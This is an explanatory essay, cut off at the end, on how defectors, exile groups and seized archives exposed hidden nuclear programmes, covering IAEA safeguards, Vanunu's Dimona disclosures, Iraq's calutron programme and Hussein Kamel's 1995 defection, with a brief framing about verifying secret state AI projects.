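# Defectors, dissidents and seized archives as sources on hidden nuclear programmes, and what they suggest about secret AI projects

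## What nuclear inspectors can see, and what they need insiders for

A clandestine nuclear weapons programme is a state's effort to build a bomb without other governments or international inspectors finding out. Since the 1980s, outsiders have learned about several such programmes from people who worked in them, from opposition groups in exile, and from papers and computer files that officials never meant to release. Some of this information was accurate and arrived when inspectors had little other evidence, but some was false. The record also bears on artificial intelligence. If governments agreed to limit advanced AI, or raced each other to build it, one of them might run a secret project, and anyone enforcing such an agreement would want to know whether an insider would reveal the project.

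How much an insider adds depends on what outsiders can find out on their own, which depends on how a state makes the material for a bomb.

### The two routes to bomb material

The hardest step in building a nuclear weapon is producing the fissile material, the uranium or plutonium whose atoms split in an explosive chain reaction. The two ways to get it are enriching uranium and making plutonium in a reactor, as Wood, Glaser and Kemp (2008) explain in *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation*.

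Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238, which cannot sustain an explosion. The useful kind, uranium-235, makes up about 0.7 per cent. Enrichment raises that share to between 3 and 5 per cent for most power stations and to about 90 per cent for a weapon. Most enrichment plants use gas centrifuges, narrow cylinders that spin a uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 drifts towards the wall and leaves the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. One centrifuge achieves very little, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands of them in cascades, with each stage feeding the next. The same kind of plant can produce power-station fuel or bomb material, so finding centrifuges does not show which one their owner intends to make.

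Plutonium barely exists in nature. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium-239. Operators then remove the spent fuel and dissolve it in a reprocessing plant, where they separate the plutonium chemically. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear material under treaty, assumes that eight kilograms is enough for a first bomb, and advanced programmes can build one with as little as 3.5, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Civilian and Military Characteristics of Plutonium* (2021).

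The plutonium route is much the easier of the two to see. A working reactor must shed heat. Zhang and von Hippel (2000), in *Using Commercial Imaging Satellites to Detect the Operation of Plutonium-Production Reactors*, used declassified American spy-satellite pictures to show that commercial satellites could pick out the vapour plumes of large cooling towers, and noted that infrared images can reveal warm water. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that instruments can detect from a distance; the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2007* (2007) charts a release and its detection by a remote detector in Japan. But all these signs come from operating plants, so a reactor still under construction produces none of them.

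Enrichment used to be just as conspicuous. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers, covered forty-four acres under one roof, employed some 12,000 people at its peak and drew nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. In a 2014 article quoted in the blog post *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025), R. Scott Kemp contrasts it with a centrifuge plant that a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build, and that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. It would fit in a school cafeteria, run on a single diesel generator and cost perhaps as little as $20 million. This is a minimum estimate, and a real programme may well be larger and clumsier. But it explains why Kemp, in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, calls detecting a clandestine centrifuge programme "enormously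 difficult".

North Korea's plutonium reactors are easy to identify and monitor from commercial satellite images, while its enrichment plants have few distinctive features and show few outward signs of operation, according to *Development of the Yongbyon Uranium Enrichment Plant Between 2009 and 2021* (2021), published on the website 38 North. Analysts have disagreed for years over one building, at Kangson. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American research group, publicly identified it as an enrichment plant in 2018, but 38 North's *New Evidence Suggests Kangson Is Not a Uranium Enrichment Plant* (2020) argued the opposite. In September 2024 North Korean state media released photographs of Kim Jong Un walking through centrifuge halls, and these appear to show the inside of Kangson, according to the Institute's *North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Facilities*. If that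 is right, analysts learned more about the building from those photographs than from six years of satellite images. 38 North's *Yongbyon Nuclear Scientific Research Center* (2025) reports that a new building at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear centre, has become a "suspected" enrichment plant, partly because it resembles Kangson. That suspicion therefore depends partly on the inference about Kangson.

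Ordinary buildings have also been mistaken for nuclear sites. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre lists a suspected centrifuge plant in Syria that was a cotton textile plant, and a round concrete foundation in Iran that looked like a reactor but belonged to a hotel.

Analysts have to find a building before they can interpret it. Sharp satellite images cover little ground, and analysts hesitate to use scarce images on remote places that may hold nothing, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Land Use for Nonproliferation Applications*. The National Interest's *How to Find a Hidden Nuclear Facility*, which discusses Iran, says that searching such a large country without leads is challenging. It adds that a state hiding a plant would work hardest to obstruct satellite imagery and human intelligence (information from people).

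Turning the material into a weapon involves calculations, tests of conventional explosives and the design of a firing system. This work would be the best evidence of a state's intentions, but it is also the hardest to detect from outside. Allison and Herzog (2025) note in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that it can take place in small laboratories or scattered facilities and is hard to observe, which is why monitoring has long concentrated on the production of fissile material. They treat enrichment and reprocessing together as activities with detectable emissions or large infrastructure. That seems right for reactors and diffusion plants, but Kemp's figures suggest it is too optimistic for a small centrifuge plant.

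### What a state owes the inspectors

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, as published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member promises in Article II not to make or acquire such a device. Article III requires these members to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the IAEA checks that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. The safeguards must cover all nuclear material in all peaceful activities on the state's territory or under its control anywhere. A state that never joined the treaty has no such general duty to account to the IAEA for its nuclear material.

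The IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972) sets out how inspections work and served as the model for the agency's agreements with individual states. Its central tool is material accountancy, which resembles a bank audit. The state divides its nuclear plants into areas, measures the material that enters and leaves each one, counts the stock and reports the figures. Inspectors take their own measurements and work out how much material is unaccounted for, within stated limits of accuracy. Seals and cameras help show that nothing was moved between visits.

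An audit of this kind can catch a state that takes uranium out of a declared plant, but it does not cover a plant that the state never reported, which inspectors call an undeclared site. A state with its own ore can supply such a plant without taking uranium from a declared one. Full accounting begins only when uranium is pure enough for making fuel or for enrichment, so the figures that inspectors check would not change, provided the state also hides the purification.

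For about twenty years the IAEA nevertheless kept to declared material at declared sites. Hans Blix, its director general from 1981 to 1997, later compared this to looking for a lost key under a street lamp because the light is better there. Laura Rockwood, for many years a lawyer at the agency, argues in the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA's State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* that this was a habit and that the law never required it. The drafters of the model agreement had considered and rejected a proposal to confine inspections to material that the state itself reported. Her reading is persuasive, but other clauses of the same agreement help explain the habit. They required the IAEA to ask for the minimum of information and to avoid undue interference in a state's nuclear work. The agency could ask for special inspections elsewhere, but only if it had a reason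 and could name a place.

The IAEA's habit of checking only what states declared ended with the discovery of Iraq's hidden programme in 1991. Inspectors had regularly visited Iraq's main nuclear research site, but the buildings they went to took up not much more than a quarter of it, as Thorne (1992) recalls in *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq*. Member states confirmed that the IAEA had to check that declarations were complete as well as correct. In 1997 its Board of Governors, the group of member states that oversees the agency, approved a model for an Additional Protocol, which a state may sign in addition to its first agreement. A state with a protocol in force must report much more, including nuclear research that uses no nuclear material and the manufacture and export of sensitive equipment. Inspectors may also visit places outside the declared plants, and collect samples there, to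 resolve a question or inconsistency, under the rules in the IAEA's *Strengthening measures*. By March 2023 protocols were in force with 141 states and with Euratom, the European Union's nuclear body, by the IAEA's count. The protocol is voluntary, so a government with something to hide can decline it.

The other change was in what information the agency would use. In December 1991 Blix told the Board that no inspectorate could search a whole country blindly, and that if a state was hiding something, inspectors needed someone else to tell them where to look. Some people thought the agency should consider only information from official channels. Blix thought it had to examine all information critically, whatever the source, because some of those offering it would have motives of their own, but that refusing it altogether would be the worse mistake. Since then the IAEA has used satellite pictures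 and other intelligence from member states alongside its own findings. The longer declarations also help, because inspectors can check a tip against them, as the US State Department's analysis of the protocol, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, notes. The agency therefore depends for its best leads on governments that choose what to pass on and when.

Environmental sampling is excellent for checking claims about a known site but of little use for finding a hidden one. An inspector wipes a surface with a cotton cloth ten centimetres square and sends the dust to a laboratory, which can detect less than a trillionth of a gram of nuclear material, according to the IAEA's *Detecting nuclear material smaller than a pin*. Analysts examine single particles for their enrichment, their age, the process that produced them and whether they have been inside a reactor, the IAEA says. A state can therefore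 remove every machine from a hall and still leave enough dust to contradict its account. But sampling detects only nuclear material, and a room where engineers only drew up plans for a warhead may contain none.

### What people and papers can supply

Satellite photographs show the size of a building, its fences and power lines, and roughly when work began. An insider who worked there can explain what the building is for, who ordered it, which designs failed and where the equipment came from, and may know of a second site that nobody has thought to photograph. An insider here means anyone with direct access to a hidden programme, whether or not they ever leave it.

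How far to trust insiders depends partly on how they reach the outside world. A defector leaves the country and tells a foreign government or inspectors what they know. Interviewers can question a defector for weeks and return to any inconsistencies. But a defector's knowledge ends when they leave, and most people in a secret programme see only their own part of it. Defectors also need things from their hosts, such as asylum, money or political backing, and may come to sense which answers please them. An agent in place stays at work and reports secretly to an intelligence service. The agent's information is fresher, and the service can ask for particular facts, but it can seldom share the evidence without endangering the agent. Inspectors may then receive a conclusion without being able to judge the evidence for it.

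A whistleblower is an insider who reports wrongdoing on their own initiative, to an authority or to the public. Nobody recruits whistleblowers or chooses the questions they answer, so they report only what they happened to see and thought was wrong. Some arms-control specialists have hoped to make such reporting systematic, with citizens reporting their own government's treaty breaches. They call this societal verification, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Global Fissile Material Report 2009* (2009) has a chapter on it.

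Exile groups, which are organised opposition groups abroad, are a less direct source than insiders because they publish claims they say come from contacts at home. They can name sites, front companies and officials, and they will publish when a government would stay silent. But they also want the regime to fall, and outsiders usually cannot question their contacts or even establish that those contacts exist.

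Seized documents are papers or computer files that inspectors or spies take from a programme without its consent. They are valuable because officials wrote them for each other, at the time, without expecting foreigners to read them. The papers that inspectors seized in Baghdad in 1991 included a progress report on weapons work, organisation charts and payrolls. Thorne writes that inspectors could see from these that the programme was large, well organised and well funded. Satellites could not have supplied that information. A genuine file can also prove intention in a way that a centrifuge cannot. That gives people a reason to forge files, so judging whether one is genuine depends heavily on its provenance, the record of where it came from and who has handled it. Spies who steal a file often have reason to keep that record secret.

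The remedy in all of these cases is corroboration, meaning support from a source that does not depend on the first one. This is hard to get, because an exile group and a newspaper may both have heard a story from the same intelligence officer, in which case their agreement adds nothing. NTI's *Commercial satellite imagery* observes that a claim about a secret plant somewhere in a desert is hard to assess, but becomes far easier to check once somebody points to the building. The insider supplies the address and the purpose, and satellite images and dust samples can then test the parts of the story that leave a physical trace.

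### Discovery, confirmation and publication

Accounts of hidden programmes often say that someone "revealed" a site, without distinguishing between discovery, confirmation and publication, which can be years apart. Discovery is when an outside government first learns of the site. Inspectors may learn of it at the same time, much later, or from the newspapers. Confirmation is when someone checks the claim against independent evidence, ideally by visiting the site. Publication is when the public learns of the site.

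An exile group may publish a claim about a hidden site that nobody has confirmed. A government that discovers a site may keep quiet to protect an agent, to watch what happens next, or to prepare a negotiation or an attack. The model agreement forbids the IAEA to publish what it learns through safeguards or to pass it to other states, apart from what its Board needs to know. A press conference may therefore tell the public something that several governments had known for a long time, and the speaker may get credit for a discovery that others made. The press conference can still matter a great deal, because a government finds it harder to ignore a site that its voters have read about.

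So three questions are worth asking about each programme. Who knew what, and when, before the insider spoke or the files changed hands? Would outsiders have found the programme anyway? Could anyone have told at the time whether the person was honest and the papers genuine?

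## Two early insiders: Israel's Dimona in 1986 and Iraq's calutrons in 1991

In 1986 Mordechai Vanunu, an Israeli technician, told a London newspaper about Israel's hidden nuclear programme. Five years later an Iraqi engineer, whose name American officials kept secret, told the US Army about Iraq's. Inspectors could check the engineer's claims on the ground within weeks, because Iraq had just lost a war and had to let them in. But Israel had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept inspectors out of its main nuclear site, so scientists had to judge Vanunu's story from his notes, his photographs and his answers to their questions.

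### What Vanunu brought out of Dimona

Dimona is Israel's nuclear research centre in the Negev desert. France secretly agreed in 1957 to supply its reactor. A week after Vanunu's story appeared, Francis Perrin, a former head of the French atomic energy programme, admitted that France had also built the underground plant there for extracting plutonium from spent fuel, according to MERIP's *Recipe for an Israeli Nuclear Arsenal* (1986).

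Vanunu worked at Dimona from November 1976 to October 1985, according to *Plutonium and Tritium Production in Israel's Dimona Reactor, 1964–2020* (Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin, 2021). He worked in several areas, including the underground plant, Machon 2. On two consecutive nights in September 1985, he secretly took about sixty colour photographs, including some of a control room and of mock-up bomb components. He left Israel in January 1986 with the photographs and his notes.

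Of the insiders who have exposed a nuclear programme, Vanunu is the clearest case of an employee acting from stated conscience. In an interview published by CounterPunch (2004), he said he had wanted the world to know how many weapons Israel had, and that it had started making hydrogen bombs, for which he saw no justification. Amnesty International UK links his photographs to his alarm when the plant began using lithium-6, an ingredient of hydrogen bombs. His alarm cannot fully explain the timing, since by his own account the lithium plant dated from 1977. He also lost his job in a round of cuts, and security officers had been worried about his political contacts with Arab students. But he took the photographs before he lost the job, so a grievance over the redundancy could explain them only if he expected it.

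### How the newspaper tested him

The Sunday Times had recently published Hitler diaries that turned out to be forged, and its editors feared a second disaster, the reporter Peter Hounam recalls in *Mordechai Vanunu*. Hounam, who had a background in nuclear physics, spent two weeks in Sydney checking Vanunu's information, and he describes the case as one of the most difficult of his career. The paper's editor at the time, Neil, says in *Andrew Neil* that it showed the material to a nuclear expert and checked Vanunu's account of his life in Israel before bringing him to London.

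In London, The Sunday Times invited Frank Barnaby, a physicist who had worked at the British weapons laboratory at Aldermaston, to question Vanunu and look for scientific flaws in his account. Barnaby found none, and was particularly impressed that Vanunu could quote the rates at which liquid flowed through the plant, from which a physicist could work out how much plutonium it made. Theodore Taylor, a former American bomb designer, studied the photographs and a transcript and was also convinced. The resulting story, *Revealed* (1986), reported that Israel would not comment on the evidence but confirmed that Vanunu had worked at Dimona.

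These were good tests of whether Vanunu had worked where he claimed and understood the process, but much weaker tests of how many bombs Israel had, because a technician in a plutonium plant does not see the stockpile.

Vanunu grew frustrated with the delay and approached another newspaper, the Sunday Mirror. He also met a woman in Leicester Square who called herself Cindy and posed as an American tourist. She worked for Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service. On 30 September 1986 they flew to Rome for a holiday, according to Eurozine's *Mordechai Vanunu*, and Israeli agents seized him there and shipped him to Israel. Staff at the Sunday Times knew only that their one witness had disappeared. Several senior editors wanted to delay or drop the story, and the chief political columnist thought it was probably a hoax. Neil overruled them and published on 5 October.

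According to *Israel's nuclear ambiguity*, how quickly Israel brought Vanunu home for trial indicates how seriously its government took his story. That seems right, although a government might pursue a man who had revealed real secrets even if some of his figures were wrong. An Israeli court tried him in secret and sentenced him to 18 years in prison. In his first interview after his release in 2004, he said the prison authorities had treated him severely (Cook, *Freedom means silence*, 2004). Fourteen years later, Israel still barred him from leaving the country or speaking to foreign journalists (The Sunday Times, *October 5, 1986*, 2018).

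### Checking the number of bombs

The Sunday Times' experts calculated that Israel had between 100 and 200 nuclear weapons, which the paper described as ten times the previous estimate. CIA analysts had reportedly told a congressional committee in 1981 that Israel had 10 to 20 weapons, and the new figure was ten times that. But according to MERIP, Leonard Spector of the Carnegie Endowment had estimated in 1985 that Israel had 20 to 25 weapons and was adding one or two a year. The new figure was only four to ten times his estimate.

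The new total rested on a claim that Dimona made 40 kilograms of plutonium a year, enough for ten bombs. Vanunu had described workers casting nine plutonium "buttons" a week, each of 130 grams, for about 35 weeks a year, and that does come to 40 kilograms. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin compared this with the flow rates in his testimony. He had said that one unit of the plant normally handled 20.9 litres an hour of a liquid containing 0.17 to 0.18 grams of plutonium per litre, and that the plant ran around the clock for 242 days a year. With the middle of that range, the sum is:

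0.175 g/l × 20.9 l/h × 24 h × 242 days ≈ 21.2 kg a year

Vanunu therefore supplied two figures, one almost double the other. Glaser and de Troullioud de Lanversin judge that his testimony was genuine but that the higher figure was "most likely incorrect". Workers may have been melting down plutonium from older weapons without his knowledge to make new ones, in which case he counted some of it twice. Making 40 kilograms a year would also have required more fuel and a more powerful reactor than they think practical. The newspaper had said the reactor's power was probably 150 megawatts, but they estimate 86.

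Their correction is not certain, because Vanunu also mentioned flow rates of up to 35 litres an hour. Ten years earlier, Glaser and Miller (2011), in *Estimating Plutonium Production at Israel's Dimona Reactor*, had taken that rate as the average and calculated about 36 kilograms of plutonium a year, though they noted persistent doubts about the reactor power this implied. The lower figure is more convincing because it fits the known design of the reactor, but it still depends on which of Vanunu's numbers described a normal day.

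If the lower figure is right, the 2021 study's yearly rates add up to about 390 kilograms of plutonium by the end of 1986. At four or five kilograms per weapon, that would have been enough for at most 78 to 98 bombs. The bottom of the newspaper's range was therefore close to the most Israel could have built.

A second error was to count potential warheads as existing ones, which made the total look firmer than it was. The technical assessment published with the story estimated that Israel had enough plutonium for 100 to 200 warheads. *Israel's Nuclear Weapons, 2014* (Kristensen and Norris, 2014) points out that in public debate this soon became a claim that Israel had that many. The newspaper's own front-page story had already described the weapons as assembled. Kristensen and Norris argue that a state normally keeps some plutonium in reserve and builds few more warheads than it can deliver.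 They put the arsenal at about 80.

Vanunu also claimed that Dimona enriched uranium with lasers and centrifuges. He had no access to those areas, and no public evidence confirms that a production plant existed.

### What governments already knew about Dimona

The United States had known about the Dimona reactor since 1960, when one of its reconnaissance aircraft photographed the dome. American inspectors visited during the 1960s and looked for signs of plutonium extraction. One of them, Edwin Kintner, described how thoroughly his team had searched and how shocked he was to learn later that Israel had fooled them (*Phone Interview with Edwin Kintner by Avner Cohen and Marvin Miller*, 1994). According to the Sunday Times, the extraction plant lay beneath an innocuous, little-used building.

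The CIA had already concluded by 1974 that Israel had built a small number of bombs. Vanunu's disclosures added evidence of the work's scale and sophistication, with photographs and a named witness. Taylor said the programme was considerably more advanced than any earlier report he knew of had indicated. Not every intelligence service was persuaded. In 1988 East German military intelligence still estimated that Israel had exactly 20 warheads, according to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*.

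The story did not change Israel's policy of neither confirming nor denying that it has nuclear weapons. Kristensen and Norris describe an unwritten understanding, reached under President Nixon, that the United States would stop pressing Israel to join the treaty as long as Israel neither tested a weapon nor admitted to having one. The newspaper story broke neither condition, which helps explain why Washington did not treat it as a reason to act.

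### Iraq's calutrons

Iraq had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the IAEA inspected its declared reactors and fuel twice a year. After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to declare everything related to nuclear weapons and authorised the IAEA to inspect whatever it needed to. The first team arrived in May 1991 to trace a suspected centrifuge programme. Iraq had one, but it had put far more resources into calutrons, machines that the United States had used to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb.

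A calutron, named after the California University Cyclotron, turns uranium into charged atoms, called ions. An electric field accelerates the ions into a beam, and a powerful magnet bends the beam inside a vacuum chamber. Heavier ions are harder to turn, so uranium-238 follows a slightly wider curve than uranium-235, and separate containers catch the two. In a uniform magnetic field the radius of the curve is

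r = √(2mV/q) / B

where m is the mass of the ion, q its charge, V the accelerating voltage and B the strength of the field. Only the mass differs between the two isotopes, and it differs so little that the radii are within about 0.6 per cent of each other. On a curve one metre in radius, the two beams end up about 13 millimetres apart after half a circle. The machine handles very little uranium at a time, and a stronger beam tends to spread, which mixes the isotopes again. Operators must also stop it to take out the product.

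American analysts had discounted calutrons because they had been slow and inefficient in the 1940s, according to the New York Times' *U.S. Is Building Up a Picture of Vast Iraqi Atom Program* (1991). Davis and Kay regard this as a major error, shared by intelligence agencies, the IAEA and independent experts, in *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992). Jay Davis, an accelerator specialist, served on two of the inspection teams, and David Kay led three. Iraq could use modern electronics to keep the machines running for longer, and it had cheap hydroelectric power that often went unused. The parts were ordinary laboratory goods that no export rule covered. The Iraqis told inspectors that they had rejected gaseous diffusion partly because buying supplies for it would attract attention.

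The analysts were partly right that calutrons were inefficient. Iraq's main calutron plant, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, had room for 70 large separators, but only eight were working when the war began. Iraq declared a total output of about 600 grams of uranium, enriched to an average of only 4 per cent. At full capacity the plant might have made enough enriched uranium for one or two bombs a year, but Davis and Kay did not know whether the Iraqis would have got it to work. The analysts' main mistake was to assume that a government with plenty of money and electricity would reject a method because it was wasteful.

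### The engineer, the discs and the convoy

While the first inspectors were in Iraq, an engineer fled the country. He reportedly drove to an American checkpoint in northern Iraq and asked for asylum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Important Iraq Nuclear Facilities Survived, Defector Says*. Some officials were unhappy that news of his defection had leaked, because Iraq might now watch its other scientists closely.

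He said that he had worked on a huge project to separate uranium with magnets, and that much of the nuclear programme had survived the bombing. He was right about the magnets. His claim about what survived is harder to assess because the press reported it second-hand. According to one report, he described facilities in deeply buried bunkers, but most of what inspectors later recovered was equipment that the Iraqis had buried in the desert.

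His evidence was so useful because other people had already collected evidence that they could not interpret. The first team had visited Tarmiya, which Iraq said was a transformer factory. The inspectors found stripped buildings and a far larger electricity supply than such a factory would need, with more than a hundred one-megawatt transformers feeding a single hall. They could rule out centrifuges and missiles. Immediately after the team left Iraq, reconnaissance photographs showed Iraqis digging up large metal discs near Tuwaitha, the main nuclear research site, and taking them away. Thorne recalls that the evidence became much clearer when veterans of the wartime American calutron programme examined the inspectors' pictures of Tarmiya, and the discs turned out to be calutron magnets.

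The three kinds of evidence were independent. The inspectors had photographed Tarmiya before anyone told them about calutrons, and the engineer played no part in producing the reconnaissance pictures. Inspectors might eventually have worked out the plant's purpose from its power supply, but the engineer told them which process to consider.

The second team went to find the magnets. On 23 June 1991 Iraqi officials kept it out of a military base at Abu Ghraib, but the inspectors could hear heavy equipment moving inside. When the officials let them in three days later, the base was empty. On 28 June the team arrived without warning at another base, near Fallujah. The guards refused entry but allowed some inspectors to climb a water tower, from which they saw about a hundred lorries leaving through the back. Colleagues drove some 30 kilometres around the base, caught up with the convoy and photographed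 it. Some of the loads were uncovered because the drivers had left in a hurry. Iraqi security men fired at the photographers, then stopped and searched them, but the inspectors kept the film. When asked to produce the convoy, Iraq assembled a different one, and the team spent two days recording that the missing equipment was not on it.

On 7 July, under threat of further UN action, Iraq declared that it had been enriching uranium with calutrons, centrifuges and chemical methods. It also admitted having nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported to the IAEA. Iraq was building a copy of the Tarmiya plant in the north, at Ash Sharqat.

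### The papers from Baghdad

Iraq still denied that it had tried to design a bomb. In September Kay returned with 45 specialists to look for the records of the weapons programme, which had the cover name Petrochemical-3. Iraqi officials had been moving the papers since the inspections began, and earlier teams had found almost none.

At dawn on 23 September the team entered a design centre in Baghdad and found reports on calculations and experiments for an implosion bomb, in which explosives squeeze a core of bomb material until it detonates. The next day it searched buildings beside the headquarters of Iraq's internal security service and found staff and purchasing records. A Pentagon official told the New York Times that a recent defector had identified the building and the room. Davis and Kay write only that the target had been known for some time and stood across the street from hotels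 where inspectors had been staying for months. The accounts could both be true if the inspectors already knew about the building and the defector told them which room to search.

Inspectors left the building with documents and computer disks hidden in their clothes. Iraqi officials then held the team in the car park for four days while television crews filmed. The inspectors read some papers to their headquarters by telephone and photographed others, so that Iraq could not suppress the contents by taking the originals back. The two sides eventually agreed to copy the documents, and some 70,000 pages went to Vienna.

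The most important document was a progress report on weapons development. The report described work on a device to start the chain reaction, calculations of how the core would behave when compressed, and early work on the firing system. Sceptics could have explained a calutron plant as a costly way to make reactor fuel, but they could not have explained this work that way. On 14 October Iraq acknowledged weapons research, and a week later it admitted that it had built the Al Atheer complex, which inspectors had already visited, for that purpose. Iraq continued to hide information, as became clear when Hussein Kamel defected in 1995.

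### How so many people kept the secret

Davis and Kay estimated in 1992 that the programme had employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers, and that the equipment and staff deployed between 1981 and 1991 might be worth $5–10 billion, citing Kay's testimony to the US Senate soon after the Baghdad seizure. These figures are rough, and experts quoted by the New York Times during the car-park siege had put the workforce at 10,000 or more. Even with 10,000 people working on the programme, foreign analysts missed its central part, the calutrons.

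Most of them probably did not know enough to reveal it. A Yugoslav firm put up the buildings at Tarmiya from Iraqi specifications. European foundries cast the magnet cores in a crude shape that would not arouse suspicion, and Iraqi factories finished them. No visible air defences or rings of fences marked Tarmiya out, although the army had closed off the whole surrounding area.

Those who did know had few safe ways to tell anyone. The Pentagon official counted at least three Iraqi defectors with detailed knowledge, all of whom had fled since the war ended. By then American troops were inside Iraq, and a scientist could reach them by car.

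Foreign governments and the IAEA also paid too little attention to warnings. The press had speculated for years about secret nuclear work in Iraq, but the IAEA's leaders had a policy of not working with intelligence agencies, and there is no record of any member state asking for a special inspection. Davis and Kay suggest that American support for Iraq in its war with Iran may have made concealment easier.

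André Gsponer, a physicist at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, claims to have recognised Iraq's plan twelve years before the inspectors did. *The origin of Iraq's nuclear weapons program* (Erkman, Gsponer and colleagues, 2008) gives his account. In the spring of 1979 a colleague, Klaus Freudenreich, told him about an Iraqi visitor who had wanted to know every detail of how their experiment's unusual magnet was built. The visitor said he was interested in storing energy, but that would have required a superconducting magnet, and this one was not superconducting. Gsponer concluded that Iraq wanted calutrons. Jafar Dhia Jafar, an Iraqi physicist who had worked with Freudenreich at CERN, had sent the visitor. Jafar later ran Iraq's bomb programme.

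Gsponer's guess was good, but he never properly delivered the warning. In 1980 he drafted a paper on the military uses of accelerators, which mentioned that Iraq had recently shown a strong interest in large magnets. He then cut the chapter containing this claim, because he had no source to cite and feared for his safety and that of former colleagues at a time when Israeli agents were attacking Iraq's nuclear suppliers. Delegates at that year's treaty conference received the shortened version. A 1995 Swiss newspaper article, which first made the story public and is reprinted in the same volume, gives the impression that the conference paper named Iraq, but by Gsponer's account only the draft did.

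There are other reasons for caution. Freudenreich saw nothing significant in the visit and said the information he had given was already in the scientific literature. Iraq eventually chose a different magnet design. The Iraqis told inspectors that they began exploring calutrons in 1982, after Israel bombed their Osirak reactor. The conversation at CERN suggests an earlier start, but it is weak evidence on its own. Gsponer also misjudged how visible the method would be, writing in the draft that a calutron plant "would be very difficult to conceal".

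He and his co-authors go further and argue that Western governments must have known about the calutrons and found them politically useful. The bombing of Tarmiya counts against this. American planners had listed the site as a possible centrifuge or missile plant, and an aircraft diverted from another mission was the first to hit its largest building. The Americans realised that the site was important, and sent bombers to destroy it, only when hundreds of Iraqis rushed to remove equipment from the damaged building.

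## Hussein Kamel's defection from Iraq in 1995

Hussein Kamel, who fled to Jordan in August 1995, had been in charge of the Iraqi nuclear programme in which the engineer who fled to American troops in 1991 had worked. Within two weeks of Kamel's flight, Iraq admitted that it had once planned to turn reactor fuel into a bomb, and it led inspectors to a huge store of hidden documents. It did both before UN inspectors first interviewed Kamel on 22 August. Popular accounts nonetheless credit him with these revelations. *a defector's revelations*, on the website of the American documentary series Frontline, lists among them a nuclear programme far more extensive than anyone had known.

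Kamel was Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the son of Saddam's cousin. He was a second lieutenant when Saddam became president in 1979, and by 1990 he was very likely the second most powerful man in Iraq, according to the Iraq Survey Group's *Regime Strategic Intent* (2004). The United States and its allies set up the group after invading Iraq in 2003 to find out what had happened to the country's weapons. It interviewed captured officials and studied Iraqi files. Kamel had no technical training, but from the late 1980s he ran Iraq's military industry, which came to include Petrochemical-3, the bomb programme.

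He had also helped to hide that programme. The group found that in 1991 he ordered officials to collect the technical papers from all the banned weapons programmes and give them to the security services. Two scientists recalled him telling a large audience in 1993 that the work would resume and expand once the inspectors had gone.

Vanunu left because he objected to the weapons, but that was not Kamel's reason. The Iraq Survey Group thinks his main reason may have been his feud with Saddam's son Uday, and King Hussein of Jordan called the affair a family crisis. The Middle East Forum traces the family's rivalries to 1982, when Saddam's mother died and he stopped taking her views into account. In late 1983 Saddam caused new tensions by marrying his elder daughter to Kamel instead of to a half-brother's son. Kamel may also have expected a revolt, because UN sanctions had brought Iraq close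 to bankruptcy.

### Two weeks in August

After the Gulf War the Security Council tied Iraq's right to export oil to its disarmament. The IAEA dealt with nuclear weapons, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), dealt with chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. By the summer of 1995 Iraq had some reason to hope the inspections were nearly over. The IAEA had already concluded that the essential parts of the nuclear programme were gone, and in June UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, reported that most of UNSCOM's work on missiles and chemical weapons was complete.

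Iraq then threatened to stop cooperating unless the Security Council moved towards lifting sanctions by 31 August. UNSCOM's *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (1995) describes what followed. On 4 August Iraq gave Ekeus a supposedly complete declaration of its biological programme, which denied that it had put germs or toxins into weapons. Kamel left Baghdad on 7 August and reached Amman, Jordan, the next day. On 13 August Iraq invited Ekeus and the IAEA to return, saying that Kamel had ordered technical staff to hide information from the inspectors without the government's knowledge. A day later Iraq dropped its deadline.

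The talks in Baghdad lasted from 17 to 20 August. On the first evening Iraq admitted filling 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. It also told the IAEA about the plan to use reactor fuel, and on the last day it sent the inspectors to the documents. The inspectors then flew to Jordan to see Kamel.

Iraq had already acknowledged producing biological agents on 1 July, before Hussein Kamel defected, so it might have confessed to more in time. But it still denied having biological weapons on 4 August and admitted to them thirteen days later. His defection explains that reversal far better than any other event in those two weeks.

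Iraq's leaders did not know what Kamel would say. If they kept silent and he talked, the inspectors would catch them lying about the matters on which sanctions depended, whereas confessing first would at least let them claim to be cooperating. His flight also gave them someone to blame, which made a confession less humiliating. They had little time to work out how much he might reveal, and as late as 28 August a committee of the Iraqi Intelligence Service (1995) was meeting to discuss the "traitor" and his reasons for escaping.

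### The crash programme

The IAEA already knew of gaps in Iraq's account of its nuclear work. The papers that inspectors had seized in Baghdad in 1991 included no progress report on the bomb programme after May 1990, and almost nothing on centrifuge research. Iraq explained the first gap by saying that its invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 had almost halted work at its atomic energy commission, according to the IAEA's *Huitième rapport du Directeur général de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* (1995). In the August 1995 talks, Iraqi officials admitted that the invasion had instead led them to start a crash programme to build a bomb.

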